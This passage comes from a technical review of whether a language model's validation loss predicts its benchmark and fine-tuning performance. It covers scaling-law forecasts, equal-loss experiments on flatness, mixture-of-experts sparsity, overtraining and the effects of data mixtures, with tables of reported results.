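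To forecast a large model's error, Gadre and colleagues predict its loss from its compute and its ratio of tokens to parameters, then put that loss into the formula. They predicted the loss of two large models to within 0.7%. To test the whole method, they forecast the error of models with 6.9 billion parameters from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. The table gives the gap between forecast and actual error as a percentage of the actual error.

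| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The forecasts of the average score across tasks are excellent, but many of the forecasts for single tasks are poor. If a model gets 40% of questions wrong, a relative error of 80% means the forecast was that it would get either 72% or 8% wrong.

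Even the forecasts of the average are less reliable than they look. Gadre and colleagues fitted the three constants to just six models. When they left out the largest, which had 1.4 billion parameters, the gap for RedPajama grew from 0.05% to 10.64%. The smallest figures in the table are therefore probably partly due to luck.

The choice of tasks also helped. From 46 available tasks, they kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 percentage points. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, and they report that adding tasks near chance did not invalidate the results. But the headline figures come from tasks on which small models had already shown some progress.

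### Choosing a recipe by its loss

With the data and architecture fixed, a developer can lower the loss by using more compute. It is harder to tell whether a change in training method that lowers the loss also makes the model more capable. Three recent studies provide evidence on this for models that have to reuse the same documents many times because text is scarce.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the recipe with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same source. Models trained the ordinary way soon began to memorize the data. Raising weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual value lowered the loss, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble) lowered it further. They estimate that with unlimited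 compute the lowest possible loss is 3.75 nats for the ordinary recipe, 3.43 with stronger weight decay, and 3.17 with large ensembles as well.

The researchers ran benchmarks only after choosing their recipes. On three tests of elementary science and physical common sense (PIQA, SciQ and ARC-Easy), models with a lower loss made fewer errors on average, and the best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by more than 9%. This is a strong test because the researchers could not have tuned their methods to the benchmarks, even by accident, and because it covers changes other than size and training time. However, the differences in loss were large, so the test shows that loss can be used to identify major improvements but provides less evidence about small ones.

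When Kim and colleagues used the recipe to continue training an existing Llama model on mathematical text, repeating the data and using ensembles helped, but stronger weight decay did not.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared two ways of stretching a limited supply of text: repeating it, and having a small language model paraphrase it, for example as a list of questions and answers or as a table. The models had between 14 million and 600 million parameters. For both methods, average accuracy on five easier benchmarks followed the same curve when plotted against validation loss in bits per byte.

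On average, the paraphrases did not improve benchmark scores beyond what the loss predicted, even though they put facts into the form of questions and answers. The small models scored close to chance on harder tests, such as GSM8K and the programming benchmark HumanEval, so Qin and colleagues measured answer loss instead, which also followed a single curve. They conclude that validation loss predicts capability regardless of the training setting. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because it comes from one text collection, small models and averages over tasks.

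Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a looser relation between loss and task scores. They trained models of 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens, and varied the text on each pass so that the models would memorize less. "Noise" replaces some input tokens with random ones, "reversal" has the model predict some documents backwards, and "offset" has it sometimes predict a token further ahead. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over five benchmarks.

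| Training method | Validation loss (nats) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% noise, reversal and offset | 3.792 | 42.9% |
| Reversal and offset | 3.824 | 42.1% |
| 15% noise | 3.826 | 42.5% |
| Offset | 3.870 | 43.3% |
| 15% noise and reversal | 3.884 | 41.2% |
| 15% noise and offset | 3.909 | 41.2% |
| Reversal | 3.910 | 42.5% |
| No change to the text | 4.000 | 41.0% |

All seven altered methods had a lower loss and a higher average accuracy than ordinary training, but the most accurate model had only the fourth-lowest loss. The model with the lowest loss was 0.4 percentage points less accurate, which is too small a difference to matter at this scale. Because the benchmark scores are so noisy, Chen, Zhang and colleagues treat them only as supporting evidence.

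The average also hides a reversal on PIQA, where ordinary training gave a score of 56.0% and six of the seven models with a lower loss scored worse, between 52.3% and 54.0%. This could be noise, or training on altered text could actually hurt performance on PIQA. One small experiment isn't enough to tell which.

### Tasks that do not follow the curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined Gadre and colleagues' published results for each of the 46 tasks separately and sorted the tasks into six groups by behavior.

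| Behavior | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves steadily, close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves, but with large fluctuations |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then rises steeply, in an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate |

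Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable, and the other 28 fell into the remaining five groups. Gadre and colleagues had taken the irregular tasks from well-known benchmarks.

The 39% figure is a good reason not to assume that a new task will follow the curve, but it is a poor estimate of how often loss fails to track ability in general. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the tasks were too hard for them. MMLU scores, for example, were close to chance. A task that shows no trend among small models may become predictable among larger ones, as MMLU did for Du and colleagues below a loss of 2.2. Breakthrough tasks also count as irregular because developers cannot forecast their improvement from small models, even though they still improve as loss falls.

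Task difficulty does not fully explain these results, though. Gadre and colleagues selected 17 tasks because small models could already do better than chance on them. One was CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, but Lourie and colleagues found that its scores were nonmonotonic.

The relationship between loss and task scores also depends heavily on the text used to measure the loss. When HellaSwag scores were plotted against loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama fell on the same curve. When the same models' scores were plotted against loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared far better, reaching higher scores even at a worse loss. This is probably because C4 consists of filtered English text, so models trained on it predict code badly. Their loss on code is therefore higher, but they complete English passages just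 as well.

On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the better training collection appeared to be RedPajama when scores were plotted against loss on C4, but C4 when they were plotted against loss on code. Magnusson and colleagues compared six training collections and found the same sensitivity to the text used to measure loss.

Lourie and colleagues then checked whether scores on a task follow the same trend in different experiments. They compared Gadre's models with 200 checkpoints from DataDecide, a separate project that also trained models on several text collections, and measured the loss of both sets on C4. Of the ten tasks the projects shared, they highlight three whose trends differed. MMLU scores improved in both, but the trends differed in shape and noise. CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. Scores on BoolQ,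 a set of yes-or-no questions, improved in Gadre's results but showed no apparent trend in DataDecide.

The projects differed in architecture, prompts and test format, and Gadre and colleagues used fewer answer options for CommonsenseQA. These differences make it hard to attribute the projects' different results to the loss. The comparison does show that a curve relating loss to score is specific to an experimental setup, and that a developer should check it again before using it in another.

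### Forecasting scores without the loss

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, agree that benchmark scores are predictable but argue that developers do not need loss to predict them. Working at Apple, they ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, accuracy on 12 benchmarks followed a simple law:

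−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If α were 0.2 and a model had an adjusted accuracy of 50%, ten times as much compute would raise it to about 65%, and a hundred times as much to about 76%.

They compared this law with the usual two-step method, using negative log-likelihood for the intermediate step. They also tried other measures, including evaluation loss, and all fitted accuracy about equally well, typically explaining more than 95% of the variation in scores.

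Despite that close fit, the two-step forecasts for larger models were off by 6.4% to 6.7% on average, compared with 2.0% for the direct law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the predicted loss compounding when it is used to predict the score. The size of the direct law's advantage is uncertain, because its average error is 4.7% in their separate breakdown by benchmark.

This finding is compatible with loss and ability being closely related. If the data, architecture and ratio of tokens to parameters are fixed, more compute lowers the loss and raises the scores together, so a developer who knows the compute gains little from predicting the loss as well. But compute can't help developers choose between two recipes that use the same amount of compute, which is where they most want to use loss. The direct law also depends on the data mixture. When Krajewski and colleagues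 trained on C4 alone, the models still improved predictably on eight benchmarks but stayed at chance on mathematics and code.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

The same relation between loss and scores can produce a correlation with a magnitude close to 1 or close to 0, depending on which models and tasks a study includes. Suppose that every 0.1-nat reduction in loss raises the expected score by 2 percentage points. Actual scores on a single task also vary around the expected value, with a standard deviation of 4 points, because of random seeds, the particular questions and quirks of the training recipe. If these variations are independent across tasks, averaging 16 tasks reduces the standard deviation to 1 point. The correlation is therefore stronger when a study averages scores over more tasks or includes models with a wider range of losses.

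| Spread of losses among the models (standard deviation) | One task | Average of 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 0.93 | 0.995 |
| 0.02 nats | 0.10 | 0.37 |

A given reduction in loss has the same effect in all four cases. The models in the top row differ so much in loss that its effect outweighs all other influences, while those in the bottom row have such similar losses that the other influences matter more. A study that includes both barely trained and fully trained models will therefore report a high correlation between loss and task scores, even if loss is nearly useless for choosing between the best models.

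BoolQ is a real example of the same effect. Lourie and colleagues explain that its scores showed no trend with loss in DataDecide because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. The trend appeared in Gadre's models, whose losses covered a wider range. So a lack of correlation among models with similar losses is weak evidence that loss is unrelated to task performance.

The effect also appears in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' table of altered training methods. Across all eight models, the correlation between loss and average accuracy is −0.64. It weakens to −0.46 without the ordinary model, whose loss is much higher than the others'. With so few models, neither figure is precise.

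Averaging scores across tasks reduces noise, which makes a real relation between loss and performance easier to see, but it also hides real differences between tasks. If one score rises by 10 points as loss falls and another drops by 2, their average still rises by 4. Xia and colleagues warned that their averages might conceal such patterns, and scores fluctuated much more when they plotted tasks individually.

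Developers often need to compare two models with similar losses. In the example above, suppose two models differ by 0.02 nats, about as much as Kaplan and colleagues saw between random seeds. The model with the lower loss has an expected advantage of 0.4 points. Given the remaining variation, it will have the higher average score on 16 tasks only about 61% of the time, and the higher score on a single task about 53% of the time. If the two differed by 0.5 nats, the model with the lower loss would almost always have the higher average score.

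More testing would help if the remaining variation were only noise, but not if one recipe really did produce better models than its loss suggests. Suppose a recipe adds 1 point to every score without changing the loss. This effect would hardly reduce the correlation among models whose losses vary by 0.5 nats. But when two models differ by only 0.02 nats, the lower loss predicts an advantage of just 0.4 points. If the model with the higher loss used the recipe, a developer who chose by loss would pick the worse model, however many benchmarks the study averaged.

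## Experiments on models with equal loss

If validation loss fully predicted downstream capability, two models with the same loss would be equally capable. Scaling studies test this only loosely, because their models usually differ in loss as well as in size and training. A stricter test compares models that have the same loss but differ in some other way, and checks whether their capabilities differ too.

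Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text, so a difference in loss of 0.01 nats could be trivial or most of what a model has left to learn. Liu, Xie, Li and Ma avoided this problem in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* by generating text from random processes whose true probabilities they could calculate.

### Text with a known floor

The experiments used three synthetic datasets. The first came from a probabilistic grammar, which builds each sentence as a tree by repeatedly splitting symbols in two until it reaches words. The task was to name which of 50 symbols covers a given stretch of the sentence, much as a linguist labels a noun phrase. The second came from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state moves at random among 100 values and produces a token at each step. The task was to identify the state at a given position. A small OPT model generated the text for the third,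 and the tasks were two standard tests on real sentences: deciding whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

The models learned to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, instead of predicting the next word. The loss works the same way. Its lowest possible value, the entropy of the text, was 3.196 nats for the grammar, 3.758 for the hidden Markov model and 1.865 for the OPT text.

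Liu and colleagues mostly measured ability by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations without changing the model. They also fine-tuned some models on the tasks.

Liu and colleagues drew the task sentences for the grammar and hidden Markov model datasets from the same distribution as the pretraining text, so distribution shift cannot explain any gap between loss and ability on either. It could contribute to a gap on the third dataset, where the pretraining text was synthetic and the test sentences were real.

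### Three routes to the same loss

On the grammar text, models with 9 million to 950 million parameters reached losses between 3.204 and 3.208 nats. But their probe accuracy on one task ranged from the low 40s to about 50%, and the small differences in loss did not explain which models did better.

Further training after the loss had leveled off raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar text and 4.0 points on the hidden Markov text. Using a larger model with nearly the same loss raised probe accuracy by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text.

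Third, Liu and colleagues changed the training algorithm. They designed an adversarial method that repeatedly fits the best classifier for the task on some examples, then adjusts the model so that this classifier fails on others, while still training the model to predict text. They also tested a hypothetical "look-up table" whose internal numbers are the true probabilities of every word.

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Grammar task A | Grammar task B |
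|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial model had 235 million parameters but did worse on task B than an ordinary model with 9 million. The comparison shows that such a result is possible, but not that it is common, since nobody would train a model this way by accident.

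The look-up table did worst even though its loss is exactly at the floor. The trained models' losses, from 3.204 to 3.208, are 0.008 to 0.012 nats above the floor, so the better models' advantage can't simply come from being closer to it. The result also limits Saunshi and colleagues' explanation of why prediction helps classification. They showed that the true probabilities can be enough to solve a task. Here, a linear classifier did much better with a trained model's internal features than with the true probabilities, so training must have arranged the information in a more usable form.

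Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect on real text. They trained a model of 330 million parameters on a collection of novels, with and without two common regularizers, weight decay and dropout. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's internal values during training. They then tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains the model to do well even after a small change to its parameters that is chosen to raise the loss. The table shows scores after fine-tuning. RTE tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

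| Training | Validation loss (nats) | QNLI | SST-2 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and weight decay | 1.85 | 84.4% | 90.8% | 62.9% |
| Neither | 1.85 | 83.0% | 89.5% | 60.2% |
| SAM only | 1.89 | 84.4% | 90.1% | 62.5% |

The SAM model had a higher loss than the unregularized model but beat it on all three tasks. The differences are 0.6 to 2.3 points and the table compares single models, so the evidence of a reversal is only suggestive.

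### Flatness and implicit bias

Liu and colleagues argue that, among models with equal loss, those that perform better downstream sit in flatter parts of the loss landscape. This landscape is a surface whose height is the loss at each possible setting of the parameters. Two models can be at the same height, one at the bottom of a narrow ravine and the other on the floor of a broad valley. A small change to the parameters raises the loss a lot in the ravine but only a little in the valley.

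They measure this with the trace of the Hessian. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the curvature in every direction. Near a minimum, adding independent noise with variance s² to each parameter changes the loss by about

expected rise in loss ≈ (s²/2) × trace

A lower trace means a flatter model. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The same small noise would raise the adversarial model's loss about 2.4 times as much as the ordinary model's. Among grammar models of different sizes, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%, with almost no change in loss. On the novels, removing dropout and weight decay raised the trace by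 about 40%, and SAM lowered it again.

Training tends to reach flat solutions even though the loss does not reward flatness. A tendency that comes from the training procedure rather than the stated objective is called an implicit bias. Liu and colleagues attribute this one to noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters using a small random sample of text at each step. Even a perfect language model cannot predict the words in the next sample with certainty, so each sample still shifts the parameters slightly. After the loss reaches its minimum, the parameters keep jittering, most strongly in the directions where the loss surface curves most.

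Liu and colleagues prove that, as the learning rate (the size of each step) shrinks toward zero, this jitter moves the model along the set of equally good solutions toward a lower trace. The movement is slow, taking on the order of 1/η² steps at a learning rate η, so halving the learning rate roughly quadruples the number of steps. This could explain why ability kept improving after the loss stopped falling. It could also explain the advantage of larger models, because a large network can reproduce any smaller one of the same family and so has a solution at least as flat. The theorem assumes that the best solutions form a smooth, connected surface and that training starts on it. It covers plain SGD, whereas many of the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate optimizer.

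Liu and colleagues use strings of balanced brackets to show why a flat model can be better at a task. The model has to fill in one missing bracket. One solution counts the surplus of left or right brackets, using two artificial neurons of which only one is active at a time. Another combines many random features whose contributions mostly cancel out. Both fill the gap perfectly, but the second is more fragile because small parameter changes upset the cancellation. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution transfers to a new task, measuring the surplus in any string of brackets, balanced or not. With n labeled examples, a classifier built on that solution is perfect with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 99.9% for ten examples.

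The evidence that flatness causes better transfer is weaker outside this toy case. The SAM experiment supports the causal claim because it changed flatness deliberately and the scores recovered, but SAM may have other effects too. Also, multiplying one layer's parameters by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten can change the trace while leaving every output the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that flatness is not necessary for good generalization, but argue that ordinary training is unlikely to produce networks with such uneven scaling between layers.

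### Probing is not prompting

If two models give the same probabilities in every context, they will give the same answers to every prompt. The differences that Liu and colleagues found at the minimum loss can therefore appear only when someone reads the models' internal numbers, fine-tunes them, or gives them inputs unlike the pretraining text. Most users of today's models do neither of the first two, since they only write prompts and read the answers.

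Developers fine-tune nearly every model before release, so the result could still matter to them. But the models in this study had at most 950 million parameters, were trained to fill in hidden words, and learned mostly from artificial text. In 2022, Liu and colleagues considered it too computationally difficult to reach the lowest possible loss on real large-scale data.

Two models with the same average loss can make different errors when that loss is above the floor, as in the example of ten deciding tokens, so even their answers to ordinary prompts can differ. Experiments with larger models on real text are needed to establish how often that happens.

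### Deep models and wide models

Kaplan and colleagues found that a Transformer's loss depends strongly on its size and hardly at all on its shape, the balance between depth (number of layers) and width. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) tested whether this also held after fine-tuning. They trained more than 200 configurations of T5, a text-to-text model, with 5 million to 30 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on 17 language-understanding tasks.

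Before fine-tuning, Tay and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that larger models predicted text better, whatever their shape. After fine-tuning, performance was much less closely related to size. In one pair, a very wide model with 12 layers had better perplexity, but a narrower one with 32 layers beat it by 1.4 to 3.4 points on all three summary scores. By choosing deep, narrow shapes, they matched the quality of the standard T5-base model with half the parameters.

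They argued that developers usually choose between models of similar size, where perplexity can lead them to pick the worse one. They did not dispute that a very large model will beat a tiny one.

This evidence comes from fine-tuned models from 2021, and the advantage of depth may not generalize. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) says that later studies reached conclusions specific to their own model families and training recipes. One of them, by Petty and colleagues, held the number of parameters fixed and found diminishing returns from adding layers.

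### More experts, lower loss, worse arithmetic

The clearest evidence about base models comes from mixture-of-experts models, a design that many leading developers use. In an ordinary (dense) Transformer, every token passes through all of the parameters. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The total number of parameters can then grow without much increase in the computation per token. If a layer has E experts and uses k of them for each token, its sparsity is

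sparsity = 1 − k/E

A layer that uses 2 of 8 experts has a sparsity of 75%, and one that uses 2 of 256 has a sparsity of over 99%.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, scientific writing and a little code. They varied the width, the number of experts (8 to 256) and the number of active experts (2 to 16). They tested the models on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, which they class as memorization tests, and on the math problems in GSM8K and a harder variant, GSM-Plus.

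Adding experts and changing nothing else lowered both training and validation loss. TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores improved as well, and followed the loss closely regardless of sparsity. Performance on the math problems improved at first, then got worse as the loss continued to fall. Here a model with lower in-distribution loss was worse at math, even though about a quarter of its training tokens were mathematics.

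Nakamura and colleagues also measured answer loss on the math problems, and it rose along with the error rate, so the scoring rule does not explain this reversal. The result did not depend on having practice problems in the training data, since the base models showed the same pattern after the team removed GSM8K's training questions and the synthetic problems based on them.

At equal training loss, models with more active experts did better at reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reasoning benefits from more computation per token, and that experts need enough text to learn from. With 2 active experts out of 8, each expert processes an average of about 31 billion of the 125 billion training tokens, compared with fewer than 1 billion when 2 out of 256 are active. The extra parameters can still store more facts, which lowers the average loss. Math performance peaked at around 20 training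 tokens per parameter, counting inactive parameters too, while performance on the memorization tasks kept improving with more parameters.

Changing the learning rate or the initial parameter values produced a similar gap between memorization and reasoning to the one seen with sparsity, which fits Liu and colleagues' claim that how a model reaches its loss matters. In a separate set of models trained mostly on Python code, scores on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP also eventually fell as sparsity rose and loss improved, provided that the models used enough computation per token.

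Differences in how loss was lowered may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Du and colleagues, who found that GSM8K scores followed a single curve against loss for models of different sizes. Du's three large models shared a recipe, and their loss fell through more training and greater size. Nakamura and colleagues lowered loss by adding parameters that are inactive for most tokens. A loss-to-score curve fitted to one kind of improvement may not hold for the other.

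The decline persisted when the models answered each GSM8K question 128 times and submitted the most common answer. It also persisted after reinforcement learning on math problems, although the pattern changed somewhat in the models that had never been trained on GSM8K-style data. All the models were trained on 125 billion tokens, and Nakamura and colleagues expect that more data could make sparser models the better choice for reasoning too. The study is therefore good evidence that loss can rank architectures wrongly, but not that sparse models are bad at mathematics in general.

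### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

A base model's scores can also improve while it becomes a worse starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the training of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Its scores as a base model rose steadily up to 3 trillion training tokens. They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

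After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. When Springer and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models to handle images, longer pretraining kept improving performance on images but made performance on other tasks drop more.

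"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" attributes this difficulty to progressive sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model trains, the more a given change to its parameters harms its performance. The paper tests this by training small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, adding random noise to the parameters, and measuring perplexity again. The same amount of noise increased perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer. As pretraining continued, the perplexity of the noisy models therefore fell at first and later rose, even though the models without noise were still improving. With more noise, the rise began earlier in pretraining.

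A simplified network shows why this can happen. Suppose it learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but gives noise another place to do harm. With noise of variance γ² in a network of width d, the extra harm is 2dγ²σ, so learning the feature helps only if

σ > 2dγ²

If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds harm of 1. A feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.04 but adds harm of 0.1. The last features a model learns are the weakest, so they improve the base model but can make the modified model worse.

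Fine-tuning does not change a model at random, and a developer can limit the damage with a smaller learning rate, though the model may then learn less. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small models on six datasets and tuned the learning rate. Very long pretraining still worsened performance on the fine-tuning task for two of the datasets and prediction of ordinary web text for four.

It is uncertain how much this matters for larger models. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, 150 times the compute-efficient ratio of 20. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a milder version. After fine-tuning on one set of conversations, late pretraining checkpoints were about as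 good at chat as the final one. Loss on similar conversations kept falling with longer pretraining, but loss on a different set stopped falling or rose slightly.

Liu and colleagues found that longer training helps, which seems to contradict the result from Springer and colleagues. Springer and colleagues point out that their own models had not converged, as models trained on web-scale text rarely do. A model that has not converged is still learning new features, which can make it more fragile. Once a model has reached the minimum loss, further training can move it to a flatter solution. In both studies, the models that tolerated parameter changes better also adapted better.

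Fragility can be estimated without fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) calculates a "margin-to-spread ratio" from the tokens that a model predicts correctly. Across 72 models with 30 million to 600 million parameters, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount of parameter noise needed to raise held-out loss by a set amount. Tolerance of noise is only indirect evidence about scores after fine-tuning.

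Choices made near the end of pretraining can have similar effects. Developers usually reduce the learning rate at this stage, which lowers the model's loss. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) cites a finding by Yano and colleagues that this can improve pretraining metrics but give worse results after fine-tuning. The paper also tested averaging the parameters of several recent checkpoints, which helps before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the averaged models' advantage largely disappeared. It was 0.51, 0.15 and −0.16 points in three comparisons.

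Models with similar benchmark scores can also respond differently to the same further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of what it had already seen. After identical fine-tuning, the six scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general capability. Identical further training then produced very different results, both when it used people's preferences between answers and when it rewarded verifiably correct answers.

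### Counting good solutions nearby

Flatness describes how much a model's loss rises when its parameters change. For post-training, it may be more useful to know how often a change improves the model's performance on a task. To study this, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, made 1,000 copies of each with random noise added to the parameters, and tested the copies on reasoning tasks.

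In the larger models, many of the random changes improved performance. The share of nearby settings that improve performance, called solution density, rose with model size. It was high enough that post-training worked by random guessing, which meant generating many altered copies, keeping the best and combining their answers. Individual changes tended to help with some tasks and hurt others. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that noise makes a model worse at predicting text overall, because a change can damage general prediction and still help with arithmetic.

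*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models. For each model, it tried 300 random changes, kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of questions, and tested those on another set so that lucky scores would not count as improvements. On GSM8K, it found improved copies for 12 of the 18 models. Improved copies were more common when a wider region of parameter settings produced the desired behavior. For the three behaviors with the narrowest regions, the search found no improved copies of any model.

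Solution density is an attractive measure for choosing a checkpoint because it concerns what a model could become after post-training, whereas validation loss describes only the current model. It takes more compute to measure, since every altered copy of the model has to be tested on questions with checkable answers. It also tends to be highest in larger and more capable models, which usually have lower loss, so loss may already predict much of what solution density predicts. Solution density would add to what loss provides only if it could show which of two checkpoints with equal loss is the better starting point for post-training.

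## Studies that change the training data

The experiments on models with equal loss tested every model in a comparison on the same held-out text. When developers change the training data, an in-distribution validation set changes too, so each model's loss is measured on different text. Many researchers blame this distribution shift for the gap between loss and capability. They argue that loss only measures how well a model predicts one kind of text, while each task depends on some kinds of text more than others.

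### A lower loss from an unchanged model

The loss on a mixture is the average of the losses on its sources, weighted by each source's share of the tokens:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 nats on web text and 1.0 on synthetic text, which is written by another model and easier to predict. If the training mixture is 90% web text and 10% synthetic, and the validation set matches it, the validation loss is 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35. If the developer moves to a 60/40 mixture and updates the validation set to match, the same model's loss falls by 0.45 nats, to 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.90. Under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, a real improvement of that size would take a model about 16 times as large.

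Real data sources can differ by this much. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, models trained on code had losses of roughly 1 to 2 nats on code, while models trained on general web pages had losses of roughly 2.5 to 4 nats on web pages.

Validation loss can even fall when the model gets worse on both kinds of text. Suppose retraining on the 60/40 mixture raises the loss to 2.55 on web text and 1.05 on synthetic text. The new validation loss is 1.95, which is 0.40 below the old 2.35, because the change in the validation text lowers the loss by 0.45 and the decline in the model raises it by only 0.05.

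Cleaning the data can raise validation loss without making the model worse at predicting the text that remains. If a tenth of a web collection is repetitive boilerplate with a loss of 0.5 and the rest has a loss of 2.7, the whole collection has a loss of 2.48. Deleting the boilerplate from both the training and validation sets raises the loss to 2.7 if the model predicts the rest as well as before.

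The same problem can arise within a single run if the data mixture changes for mid-training. Sun and colleagues saw the relation between loss and capability change abruptly at that point. Developers can report the loss on each source separately to avoid being misled.

### No fixed text is neutral

Another solution is to use the same validation set for all the models. Then the loss can change only if the predictions change, but the result depends on what the set contains. In this invented example, the second model has learned more about synthetic text and slightly less about web text.

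| Loss in nats | Model trained on 90/10 | Model trained on 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Synthetic text | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Fixed 90/10 validation set | 2.350 | 2.375 |
| Fixed 60/40 validation set | 1.90 | 1.85 |

Each model has the lower loss on the validation set that matches its own training mixture. The second model's loss is lower whenever synthetic text makes up more than 20% of the validation set. The right share of synthetic text depends on what the model is for, so it cannot be determined from the losses.

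A fixed held-out set works well when the training corpora are closely related. When Qin and colleagues compared repetition with paraphrasing, they always measured loss on original documents, so adding paraphrases couldn't lower the loss just by making the test text easier. The set may have slightly favored repetition, since repeated documents look more like the held-out ones than paraphrases do. But the shared curve of benchmark scores suggests any bias was small.

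The choice of validation text matters more when developers use the loss to design a training mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, reports that most methods adjust the mixture to minimize validation loss, so a narrow validation set can lead them to a mixture that works poorly elsewhere. *Domain2Vec* (2025) minimizes loss on Pile-CC, the web portion of The Pile, because earlier work had found that this loss correlated most strongly with downstream scores. However, that correlation came from particular models and benchmarks, and it could weaken once developers choose data specifically to lower that loss.

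*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) used validation loss to choose mixtures of fine-tuning data and found that lower perplexity did not consistently give better benchmark scores. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, a simpler weighting scored better on average. The paper attributes this to differences between the validation text and the benchmarks. That explanation is plausible, but noisy scores could produce the same pattern.

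### Fit to 546 kinds of text

Paloma, by Magnusson and colleagues, compares six training corpora on 546 kinds of text, or domains. The researchers took about 100,000 tokens from most domains, so a small online forum could count as much as a large one. Most of the domains do not come from Common Crawl, although it supplies most of a typical training set.

Magnusson and colleagues measured perplexity on the combined text, excluding code and three sources with a lot of toxic language. Models trained only on Common Crawl pages had higher perplexity than those also trained on curated sources such as books and academic papers. They caution that this ranking depends on how many tokens they took from each domain. The web-only models would have compared better on a validation set with more web pages.

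The web-only models also failed suddenly in particular domains. On code in Max, a programming language for music, one had a perplexity of 21,652 and another 1,409. On some sources, their perplexity went up and down as training continued. The gaps between the other three models were mostly stable, so short training runs might be enough to predict how well corpora like theirs prepare a model for each source.

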